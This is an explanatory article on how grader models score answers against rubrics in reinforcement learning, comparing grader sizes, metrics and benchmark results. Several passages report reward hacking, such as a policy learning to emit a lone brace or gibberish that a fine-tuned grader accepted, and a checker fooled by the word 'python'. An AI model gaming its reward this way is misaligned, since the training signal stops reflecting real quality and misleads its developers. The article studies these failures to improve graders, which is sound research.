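# Grader model size and capability in rubric-based reinforcement learning

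## How a grader model turns a rubric into a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions that have no answer key. For each prompt, a person or, more often, another language model writes a rubric: a list of criteria, most of them weighted, that a good answer should meet. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several answers. A second language model, the grader (also called a judge or verifier), decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The weighted total of these verdicts becomes the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. Since the policy learns only from these verdicts, a small or cheap grader might train it badly. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on how often that happens.

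### Why use a rubric at all

A grader model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model on maths and code with simple rule-based rewards, comparing final results with known answers and using a compiler to run code against test cases. The company did not use learned reward models, which are networks that output a score, for these tasks because, in its experience, they led to reward hacking, where the training reward rises without a matching rise in real quality. It did use them for general chat, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

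No program can check whether medical advice is good, and matching it against a reference answer fails because two good answers to a patient's question may share hardly a sentence. The usual substitute is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models need a great many comparisons and tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases, so they train on rubrics instead. One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives weight 5 to using the right formula, 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents and 4 to explaining why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, with smaller weights for four other items. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers, with about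 7.5 criteria per question for some 20,000 questions. In this framework, an automatic check is a rubric with one criterion, graded by a program.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria from Constitutional AI (2022), which used one fixed set of principles to guide AI feedback on every prompt, through Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into rewards. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though those reports only partly document the practice.

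### One training step

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each training step, the model sampled 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them. With an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, grading each criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts per prompt at each step, which explains the interest in cheap graders.

Grading is an ordinary request to a language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the full grading prompt, which gives the grader the question, the answer and all the criteria at once. For each criterion, the grader returns a short explanation and then true or false. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies every part, except that items after "such as" are treated only as examples.

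Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ for the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for not met. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is the share of the available weight that the answer earned:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. When the grader does not find a fault, Mahmoud and colleagues add the absolute value of its weight to the score. They then divide the score by the sum of all absolute weights, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and return one rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but nobody can trace the reward to a particular verdict.

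The rewards next go into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in all the training runs described in this section unless the text says otherwise. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. Write $\mu$ for the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

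$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. To keep the policy from moving too far at once, the update also limits the size of each change and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

For example, a grader might score a group of two answers against a rubric with three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2. Answer A meets the first and third criteria, and answer B meets only the first. The grader's only mistake is to credit B with the second criterion.

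| | Weight 5 | Weight 3 | Weight 2 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct verdicts | met | not met | met | 0.7 | +1 |
| B, correct verdicts | met | not met | not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, grader's verdicts | met | not met | met | 0.7 | −1 |
| B, grader's verdicts | met | met | not met | 0.8 | +1 |

One wrong verdict in six has reversed the update, and training now favours the worse answer.

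If the grader had made the same mistake on A, A would score 1.0 and B 0.8, and both advantages would be correct. Uniform leniency does no harm here, but errors that affect only some answers in the group distort the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make such errors worse, especially when the answers hardly differ in score. Suppose 16 answers should all score 0.5 and the grader wrongly credits one of them with the second criterion. That answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. These figures would be the same if the criterion had weight 1, because the division cancels the size of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow.

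### What makes a grader capable

Comparisons of "weak" and "strong" graders rarely vary only one thing at a time. Parameter count is the simplest measure of capability, and it is a reasonable guide within one model family but can mislead badly across families. Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate graders judge the same medical answers and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger model by total parameters, agreed on 61.9%. Developers have not published the sizes of many commercial graders, including GPT-4o-mini.

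Model generation matters separately from size, because a newer model may do more with the same number of parameters. In the same comparison, GPT-5-nano, the smallest model of its generation, reached 89.4%, against 82.9% for the older GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5-nano also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of generation from that of written reasoning, a third kind of capability. Reasoning before the verdict can help a grader with a hard criterion. It also gives the text being graded more chances to mislead the grader, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, based on tests of maths graders. They submitted worthless answers in various forms, such as bare symbols or a confident explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which writes out its reasoning, accepted one kind of worthless answer 37.8% of the time. A specialised grader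 with half a billion parameters that outputs only a verdict was misled at most 0.4% of the time on the six main kinds of attack.

That small model had the fourth kind of capability, training for grading itself. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) does this with rubrics. It fine-tunes a Qwen3-8B grader on the output of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the grader then judges all the criteria in a single pass. This distilled grader takes only as much compute to run as an 8-billion-parameter model, but may have much of the larger model's skill at this one task.

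### Scoring a grader on fixed answers

An easy way to assess a grader is to collect some answers and count how often its verdicts on them match trusted ones. The trusted verdicts come from human experts or from a reference grader, a stronger model or panel that plays no part in producing the reward. The share of verdicts that match is the grader's agreement, or accuracy.

Measuring a grader by its agreement with experts can make a lenient grader look better than it is. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected expert verdicts on 2,464 criteria for investment-banking tasks, and the work met 66.3% of them. A program that always prints "met" would therefore agree with the experts on 66.3% of criteria without catching any failures. The table below uses similar round numbers, with 100 criteria of which the answers meet 66. It compares that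 program with a hypothetical grader that recognises 62 of those 66 but also wrongly credits 10 of the other 34.

| | Always "met" | Invented grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 66% | 86% |
| False positives, share of all verdicts | 34% | 10% |
| False positives, share of unmet criteria | 100% | 29% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.67 |

A false positive is a criterion that the grader credits and the reference rejects; a false negative is the reverse. Researchers count these errors in two ways, which give very different figures. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on medical answers. These are shares of all verdicts, since they add up to 100% with the grader's 82.9% agreement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-positive rate as a share of the cases that deserve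 rejection. The invented grader's 10% becomes 29% under that definition.

F1 measures how well a grader handles one type of verdict. It is twice the number of correct verdicts of that type, divided by the same number plus all the errors. The invented grader gets 124/138, or 0.90, for "met" and 48/62, or 0.77, for "not met". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.84, so it gives both verdicts equal weight even if one is more common. *LiveMedBench* (2026) and *ClinConsensus* (2026), two medical benchmarks, both use macro-F1, following the procedure of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Dücker and colleagues report F1 for unmet criteria alone, which would give the same grader 0.77. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version of F1.

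Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. In the invented example, 72 of the grader's 100 verdicts are "met", as are 66 of the reference verdicts, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.72 × 0.66 + 0.28 × 0.34, or 57%, of criteria. Kappa divides the grader's agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The grader agrees with the reference on 86% of criteria, so its kappa is (0.86 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or 0.67. The bankers who supplied the trusted verdicts for Dücker and colleagues agreed with each other on only 92.1% of criteria, a kappa of 0.82, so no grader can be expected to match them perfectly.

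### Why a good score may not carry over into training

A developer ultimately wants to know how good the policy is after training with a given grader. Finding out requires a full training run for each grader, then assessing the result with a reference grader, an outside benchmark or human readers. Each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half. Measuring agreement on fixed answers takes far less computation, so it is often used instead.

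It is a poor stand-in because the answers change during training as the policy learns from the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from those that depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors mostly slow learning. Before the division by the standard deviation, they multiply the useful signal by one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. For the invented grader, that leaves 1 − 0.29 − 0.06, or 65%. The policy still moves in the right direction, though with a fixed training budget it may end up performing worse.

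When a specific trigger causes a grader error, the policy can learn to produce that trigger. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. How often an error occurs at the start of training is therefore a weak guide to the harm it will do, because GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

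Huang and colleagues saw this happen without planting an error. Their task was maths, in effect a one-criterion rubric, and their grader judged only answers that a rule-based check had rejected. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the grader. On a fixed set of answers, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. Then they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about 450 iterations the training reward rose sharply, while scores from GPT-4o, the reference grader, fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or gibberish, which the fine-tuned grader accepted. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on six maths benchmarks, against 57.3 for a policy trained with the same small model before it was fine-tuned.

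Training a model to grade does not seem to be the problem in itself. The original small model accepted 23.6% of bare-symbol answers in a direct test, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy failed to exploit this only because it was too weak. A 3-billion-parameter grader that was also fine-tuned, but output only a verdict, gave rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

Rubrics leave more room for this than maths answers do, because the meaning of a criterion can change with the answers being graded. Shan and Shao give the example of "factual accuracy", which tests something different when a policy is mostly wrong than when it is mostly right. The fixed answers used to check a grader also tend to come from models other than the policy being trained. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their graders against medical experts on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The weak training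 grader had a macro-F1 score of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, yet the two produced very different results when used in training.

Training can be slow even when the grader makes few errors, if it gives every answer in a group nearly the same score. When all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a related point with learned reward models and ordinary policy-gradient training. The spread of a reward model's scores across the policy's answers correlated strongly with the policy's improvement, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

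## Grader size and agreement with expert verdicts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, set the pattern for testing graders one criterion at a time. Physicians read chatbots' replies to health questions and marked whether each reply met a given criterion. A grader then judged the same replies against the same criteria, and macro-F1 measured how closely its verdicts matched the physicians'. Comparing two physicians' verdicts in the same way gives a human baseline. OpenAI's standard grader was GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models in the GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano cost about a fifth and a twentieth as much to run.

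Several groups have since repeated the comparison with other experts and newer graders. Accuracy generally rises steeply with size among the smallest models and then levels off. Newer small models reach that plateau more easily. The main exception is grading long transcripts of AI agents at work, where large graders are still clearly more accurate.

### The curve in 2025

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of graders by size. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, with 15 to 60 criteria for each. The same experts then gave 7,347 verdicts on reports by three models (o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1). Wang and colleagues tested dozens of graders against about half of these verdicts. Each grader saw a report and one criterion at a time, but not the original task.

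| Grader | Macro-F1 | Bias index | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | 13.8 | $0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.4 | 1.5 | $2.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 0.9 | $11.31 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63.2 | 8.2 | $0.29 |
| GPT-5 nano, low reasoning | 75.4 | 1.8 | $0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 77.5 | 1.9 | $0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1.0 | $41.46 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 8.5 points higher in macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 nano, but the full GPT-4.1 scored no higher than mini and costs five times as much. Meta's Llama models showed similarly diminishing gains over a wider range of sizes, rising from 45.7 at 1 billion parameters to 66.2 at 3 billion, 73.2 at 8 billion, 75.4 at 70 billion and 77.0 at 405 billion. A later 70-billion-parameter version, Llama 3.3, scored 76.7, so better training improved the score almost as much as a nearly sixfold increase in size.

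Wang and colleagues report a 20.8-point difference between nano and mini in their headline score, which is macro-F1 minus a bias index. The index measures how unevenly a grader treats the three models that wrote the reports. GPT-4.1 nano marked criteria as met in o3's reports at a rate 14.5 percentage points lower than the experts did, but was within about 2 points of the experts for the other two models. In training, all the answers come from one policy, so a bias for or against a particular model would cancel out. But a grader that is influenced by one model's style may also be influenced by differences in style within a group of answers.

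Written reasoning can close much of the gap between small and large graders. GPT-5 nano trailed GPT-5 by 13.8 points with minimal reasoning, but by only 2.7 points at the low reasoning setting, which used about 140 output tokens per verdict. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 41.5, below the 1-billion-parameter Llama, while the version that answers immediately scored 75.5.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar plateau in law and finance. Two experts and three graders judged GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.802 with the two experts, and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had 0.801. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, had 0.765. The experts' macro-F1 with each other was 0.813. Both the graders' and the experts' scores were higher than those in HealthBench. Akyürek and colleagues chose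 o4-mini as their grader because it was cheaper.

A developer in 2025 therefore had little reason to pay for the largest grader to score fixed answers, but a few points of macro-F1 may matter more in training, as they seem to have for Mahmoud and colleagues' two graders.

### Small graders in 2026

In the most recent medical test, a fairly small open model scored about the same as the best commercial one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. For 77 of them, two physicians independently judged a chatbot's reply against each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics processor, had a balanced F1 of 0.851 against the resulting 997 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.850, Gemini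 3.8 Flash 0.847, Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.824 and GPT-6.1-Sol 0.795. Qwen's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.826 to 0.874, so the top three scores are too close to rank reliably.

In this test, reasoning before the verdict lowered Qwen's score to between 0.820 and 0.825. Reasoning may help most when a grader is weak. Hisada and colleagues also found that 7.3% of Qwen's verdicts changed when it graded the same replies a second time against the same criteria. A grader with a good average score can therefore still add noise to a reward.

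*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tests models that help doctors with patient conversations and records. It reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model, agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 criteria, and on more than 91% in every category of criterion. These are raw agreement rates, which can make a lenient grader look more accurate than it is, and all the graded answers came from one model, GLM-5.

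Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three graders from their vendors' fast, low-priced tiers against HealthBench's physician labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the majority of physicians on 79.6% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. The 9-point spread shows that a low price alone is a poor guide to a grader's accuracy.

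The study also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. On the HealthBench labels, Jev reached 77.1% and Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, reached 75.4%. Across all nine sets of human labels, 5,003 verdicts cost about six cents with Jev, 29 times as much with Luna, and 325 times as much with Gemini.

Other medical tests are less favourable to small open models. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared graders with physicians on five sets of clinical cases. In one set, Claude agreed with physicians on 82% of scores, while physicians agreed with each other on 77%. But no single model matched the physicians' agreement on all five sets, and the open models were generally further from it. Graders' strictness also changed with the task. GPT-5 was the most generous of three commercial graders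 on one set but gave scores 15 points below the physicians' on another.

### Which criteria need a larger grader

Averages include many criteria that almost any grader gets right. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, removed most of these by keeping only the criteria on which four models disagreed when grading answers to instruction-following tasks. The four models then judged the remaining criteria again, one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the rest, and the 1,452 on which these two agreed became the hard set.

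The labels therefore come from models. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85%. Each grader's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria it credits and the share of unmet criteria it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

On the easy set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 76.6%. The newer Qwen3-8B beat both with 81.7%, and Qwen3-235B reached 89.9%. On the hard set, scores varied widely even among the large models. GPT-4o fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard set. Both hard-set scores are only a little better than guessing. GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.9% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. o3, which had helped to write the labels, scored highest at 84.8%.

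The number of criteria a grader judges per call can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. Pan and colleagues compared grading one criterion per call with grading the whole list in a single call, letting the grader explain its verdicts in both cases. With one criterion per call, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4%. GPT-4.1 fell to 70.4% when it graded the whole list at once, below Qwen's score with separate calls. Sending whole rubrics to an expensive grader during training to save on calls may therefore cancel its accuracy advantage.

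Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, offer the clearest evidence on how agreement varies with the kind of criterion. They collected human verdicts on 2,458 criteria, some for research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and others for records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens. One criterion requires the agent not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. In their example, the agent rightly refuses to show a secret key but reveals a hidden instruction while explaining why. The grader marked the criterion as met based on the refusal, but the human label is "not met".

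The table below uses their balanced accuracy scores, in percent, to compare Qwen3.5-9B with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Kind of criterion | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: numbers and dates | 90.6 | 93.8 | 3.2 |
| Reports: format | 91.7 | 95.6 | 3.9 |
| Reports: facts | 86.3 | 93.8 | 7.5 |
| Reports: logic | 83.9 | 95.7 | 11.8 |
| Coding: planning | 74.0 | 83.7 | 9.7 |
| Coding: requested outcome | 71.5 | 84.7 | 13.2 |
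| Coding: use of tools | 74.0 | 90.3 | 16.3 |
| Coding: system and project rules | 66.8 | 87.3 | 20.5 |

The small grader agrees with expert verdicts almost as often as the large one when it can check a criterion at one place in the text. The gap is wider when the grader has to follow an argument, and wider still when the evidence may be anywhere in a long record. For instance, to verify that an agent never broke a rule, a grader has to inspect every step.

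Within the Qwen3.5 family, tripling the size to 27 billion parameters added only 1.7 points on reports and 2.4 on coding. The best grader on reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.9 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter model, and the best on coding, GPT-5.4, scored 15.4 points higher. For coding records, scores keep rising at grader sizes where they level off for medical or legal answers. Model generation again mattered more than parameter count. On reports, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6%, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1%.

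Part of the deficit on coding seems to come from lenient grading. On a fifth of the data, Peng and colleagues told graders to credit a criterion only if the agent had met it explicitly and completely. This instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A developer who tunes the prompt on a large grader and then switches to a small one could easily misjudge both graders.

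How much a larger grader helps also depends on the subject. In the *ProfBench* results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on physics, 14 points below GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. On chemistry it scored 69.3, slightly above GPT-5's 68.2 and within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A larger grader helps with physics criteria, but something other than size limits all these graders on chemistry.

In all these tests the grader receives a finished rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tested graders that had to work out the criteria themselves. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to compare, many because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. People wrote a rubric for each pair without seeing the answers, and the grader had to pick the answer that people preferred. GPT-4o-mini, judging without a rubric, chose correctly only 40.2% of the time, below the 50% expected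 by chance. Systems that wrote their own rubrics first reached about 58%, and replacing those rubrics with the human ones added about 27 points. Extra computation at grading time kept helping with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with the models' own. These results measure choices between answers, so they are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores, but they suggest that a grader's accuracy in applying a good rubric is weak evidence of its ability to write one.

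### How much of the plateau is expert disagreement

Disagreement among experts could explain why agreement with their verdicts levels off as graders get larger, because beyond a certain point a better grader would no longer score higher. The size of this effect depends on how a study produced its labels.

Hisada and colleagues report that all nine of their grader configurations beat the agreement between individual physicians, which was 0.756. The comparison flatters the graders. Each physician was up against another fallible physician, while the graders faced labels that a group had already corrected. Suppose that two physicians are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

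$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.756, \qquad p \approx 0.86$$

A single physician would then match the corrected labels about 86% of the time, close to the best grader's F1 score of 0.851. This estimate is rough because it treats F1 as plain agreement and assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones are not. Still, it suggests that the best graders in that study were about as good as one physician.

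Peng and colleagues found that their two groups of annotators agreed with each other on 90.4% of criteria. On reports, the groups had balanced accuracies of 95.4% and 93.6% against the final labels, which were settled after review. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same, at 94.7%, so these labels leave little room to show that another grader is better. On coding, the two groups averaged 90.5% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6%, a gap that human disagreement cannot explain.

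The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for *PRBench*, where the graders were compared with individual experts' uncorrected verdicts. An agreement of 0.813 between two experts implies that each is right about 90% of the time, so a perfect grader would score about 0.90 against either of them. The actual graders scored 0.80. On these assumptions, about half of the 20-point gap from perfect agreement comes from the experts' mistakes and the rest from the graders'.

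In *ProfBench*, by contrast, two more experts judged 1,127 of the pairs again, and the raters agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.912. If "met" and "not met" were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 96% of verdicts. Yet the best grader had a macro-F1 of only 79.2. Expert disagreement can explain perhaps 2 of the 21 points it fell short of a perfect score, so the graders must share some other weakness. This may be because the experts knew the task and had written the criteria themselves, while the graders saw neither the task nor the experts' reasons.

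Rao and Callison-Burch found more direct signs of a shared weakness. On criteria with several ordered levels, such as ratings of essays or dialogue, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the low-priced language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Each vendor's more expensive model repeated those errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were not in the rubric. If so, a larger grader would not help, because the rubric would still lack the information it needs.

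Peng and colleagues found much less overlap among the errors of three frontier graders, 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. However, they used a different measure, and they had removed ambiguous criteria and reviewed every disputed label. The contrast fits the idea that unclear criteria lead graders to share more of their mistakes.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) describes five models fine-tuned on human marks for two computer-science exams. On one exam, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average error before training, at 7.99 marks, and training reduced it to 2.01. All five models finished between 1.75 and 2.01, so the choice of model made little difference after training. Most of the remaining errors were on students whose marks the two human graders had disagreed about.

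A grader can also agree with expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an automated grader with the majority of three physicians on 1,296 verdicts and found a macro-F1 of 0.930. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements between those two. The physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69. To measure graders better on such criteria, a developer needs more experts per verdict or a clearer criterion before trying a larger model.

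The amount of disagreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians each gave 82,500 verdicts on the same answers from 11 models. Macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models. It was below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models whose answers produced the most agreement, and in over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest score a grader could be expected to reach would therefore change as a policy's answers change during training, even with the same rubric and grader.

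## Can a detailed rubric make a small grader sufficient?

A good rubric can make grading much easier. In the sodium bicarbonate example, one criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. The grader only has to find the dose in the answer and compare it with that figure. Without the rubric, it would have to work out the right dose itself, and a small model might get it wrong.

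If a detailed rubric generally makes a small grader sufficient, a developer can use a strong model once to write each rubric and a cheaper model to produce the millions of verdicts. The evidence for this is good on questions with a definite answer, as long as the grader is given that answer, either in the rubric or alongside it. The evidence is weaker for open-ended work. Most of the evidence also comes from grading fixed answers, which were not produced by a policy trained against the grader.

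### Medical answers in 2025

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help small graders match larger ones, using pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. Graders of several sizes rated each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric for that question. A grader was right if it rated the better answer higher. Rubrics raised the accuracy of every grader and helped the smallest ones most, which narrowed the gap between small and large graders. Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer also helped, but less.

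The way the pairs were made favours rubrics. Clinicians had approved each better answer, and the reasoning model o3 produced the worse answer by damaging the good one, for example by removing a safety warning, replacing specific advice with generalities or adding an outdated medical claim. People then checked that the damaged answers were worse, which left 3,027 pairs. A checklist is good for spotting missing facts. The rubrics probably also came from the approved answers, since those are the natural reference answers for these questions. If so, each rubric partly described the answer that the grader was supposed to prefer.

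*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) ran a similar test with Qwen graders of various sizes. The graders did worst with no rubric, better with criteria that many questions share, and best with criteria for the specific question. Broad criteria often led a grader to credit both answers, which produced ties. But the bad answers in this test came from a model instructed to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so criteria for the right question would expose them almost automatically.

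Gunjal and colleagues also used four graders to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts, each with and without rubrics. The table gives the final scores of the eight policies, in percent.

| Training grader | Without rubric | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
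| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small graders approximate large ones, and the smallest grader, with 7 billion parameters, did rise from last place to second. The other results in the table support this conclusion less well. The range of scores across graders narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9, entirely because of the 7-billion-parameter grader. The policies trained with the other three graders finished within 0.5 points of one another without rubrics but 2.9 points apart with them. The 14-billion-parameter grader gained almost nothing from rubrics and came last. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the table has only one score per grader and no error bars.

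Two details of the set-up also limit what the table can show. The graders read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately they judge single criteria. GPT-4o-mini also scored the policies in the paper's main comparison. If it scored these policies too, the one trained on its ratings had an advantage, because that policy had learned to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

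The content of the rubric made a larger difference than the choice of grader. In another set of runs, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained on 1-to-10 ratings alone scored 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the grader could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 32.0% when the grader had a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer. When a model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, the score was 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians.

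Giving the rubric writer reference answers helped more than using a stronger model to write the rubrics. Without reference answers, the policy scored 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that the smaller o3-mini wrote using reference answers.

### An exam graded by cheap and frontier models

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, makes the boldest version of the claim that a detailed rubric can make a small grader sufficient. Lin took 24 open-ended questions, each worth 1 to 25 points, from three Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from physics to Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam papers. Lin counts the official answer, any published criteria, and the points for each level of performance as part of the rubric.

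Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered all the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of these six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 marks, each a fraction of the points available for one question. As a check, two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded every sheet once at each of the same three effort levels.

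The graders passed the basic tests. They gave the blank sheet zero every time, and the official answers received 99% of full marks on average. To measure how far the graders agreed on the six real sheets, Lin used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a standard measure in educational testing:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

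Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance in marks due to real differences between answers, and $\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$ is the variance due to some graders being more generous overall. The last term covers everything else, such as one grader's dislike of a particular answer. An ICC of 1 means that the graders are interchangeable, and an ICC near 0 means that the mark depends on who graded the answer or on luck.

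The six cheap graders had an ICC of 0.922 (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.966). After Lin averaged each grader's three marks, the answer accounted for 95.6% of the variance, the grader for 0.2%, and particular combinations of grader and answer for 4.3%.

The 0.2% measures overall generosity, which GRPO cancels out, so it is the wrong figure to use for training. The errors that distort training affect one answer but not others to the same question, and they are part of the 4.3%. The 95.6% is also partly a result of mixing 24 questions, some of which were harder than others. GRPO only compares answers to the same question, where the real differences are smaller and the same errors matter more.

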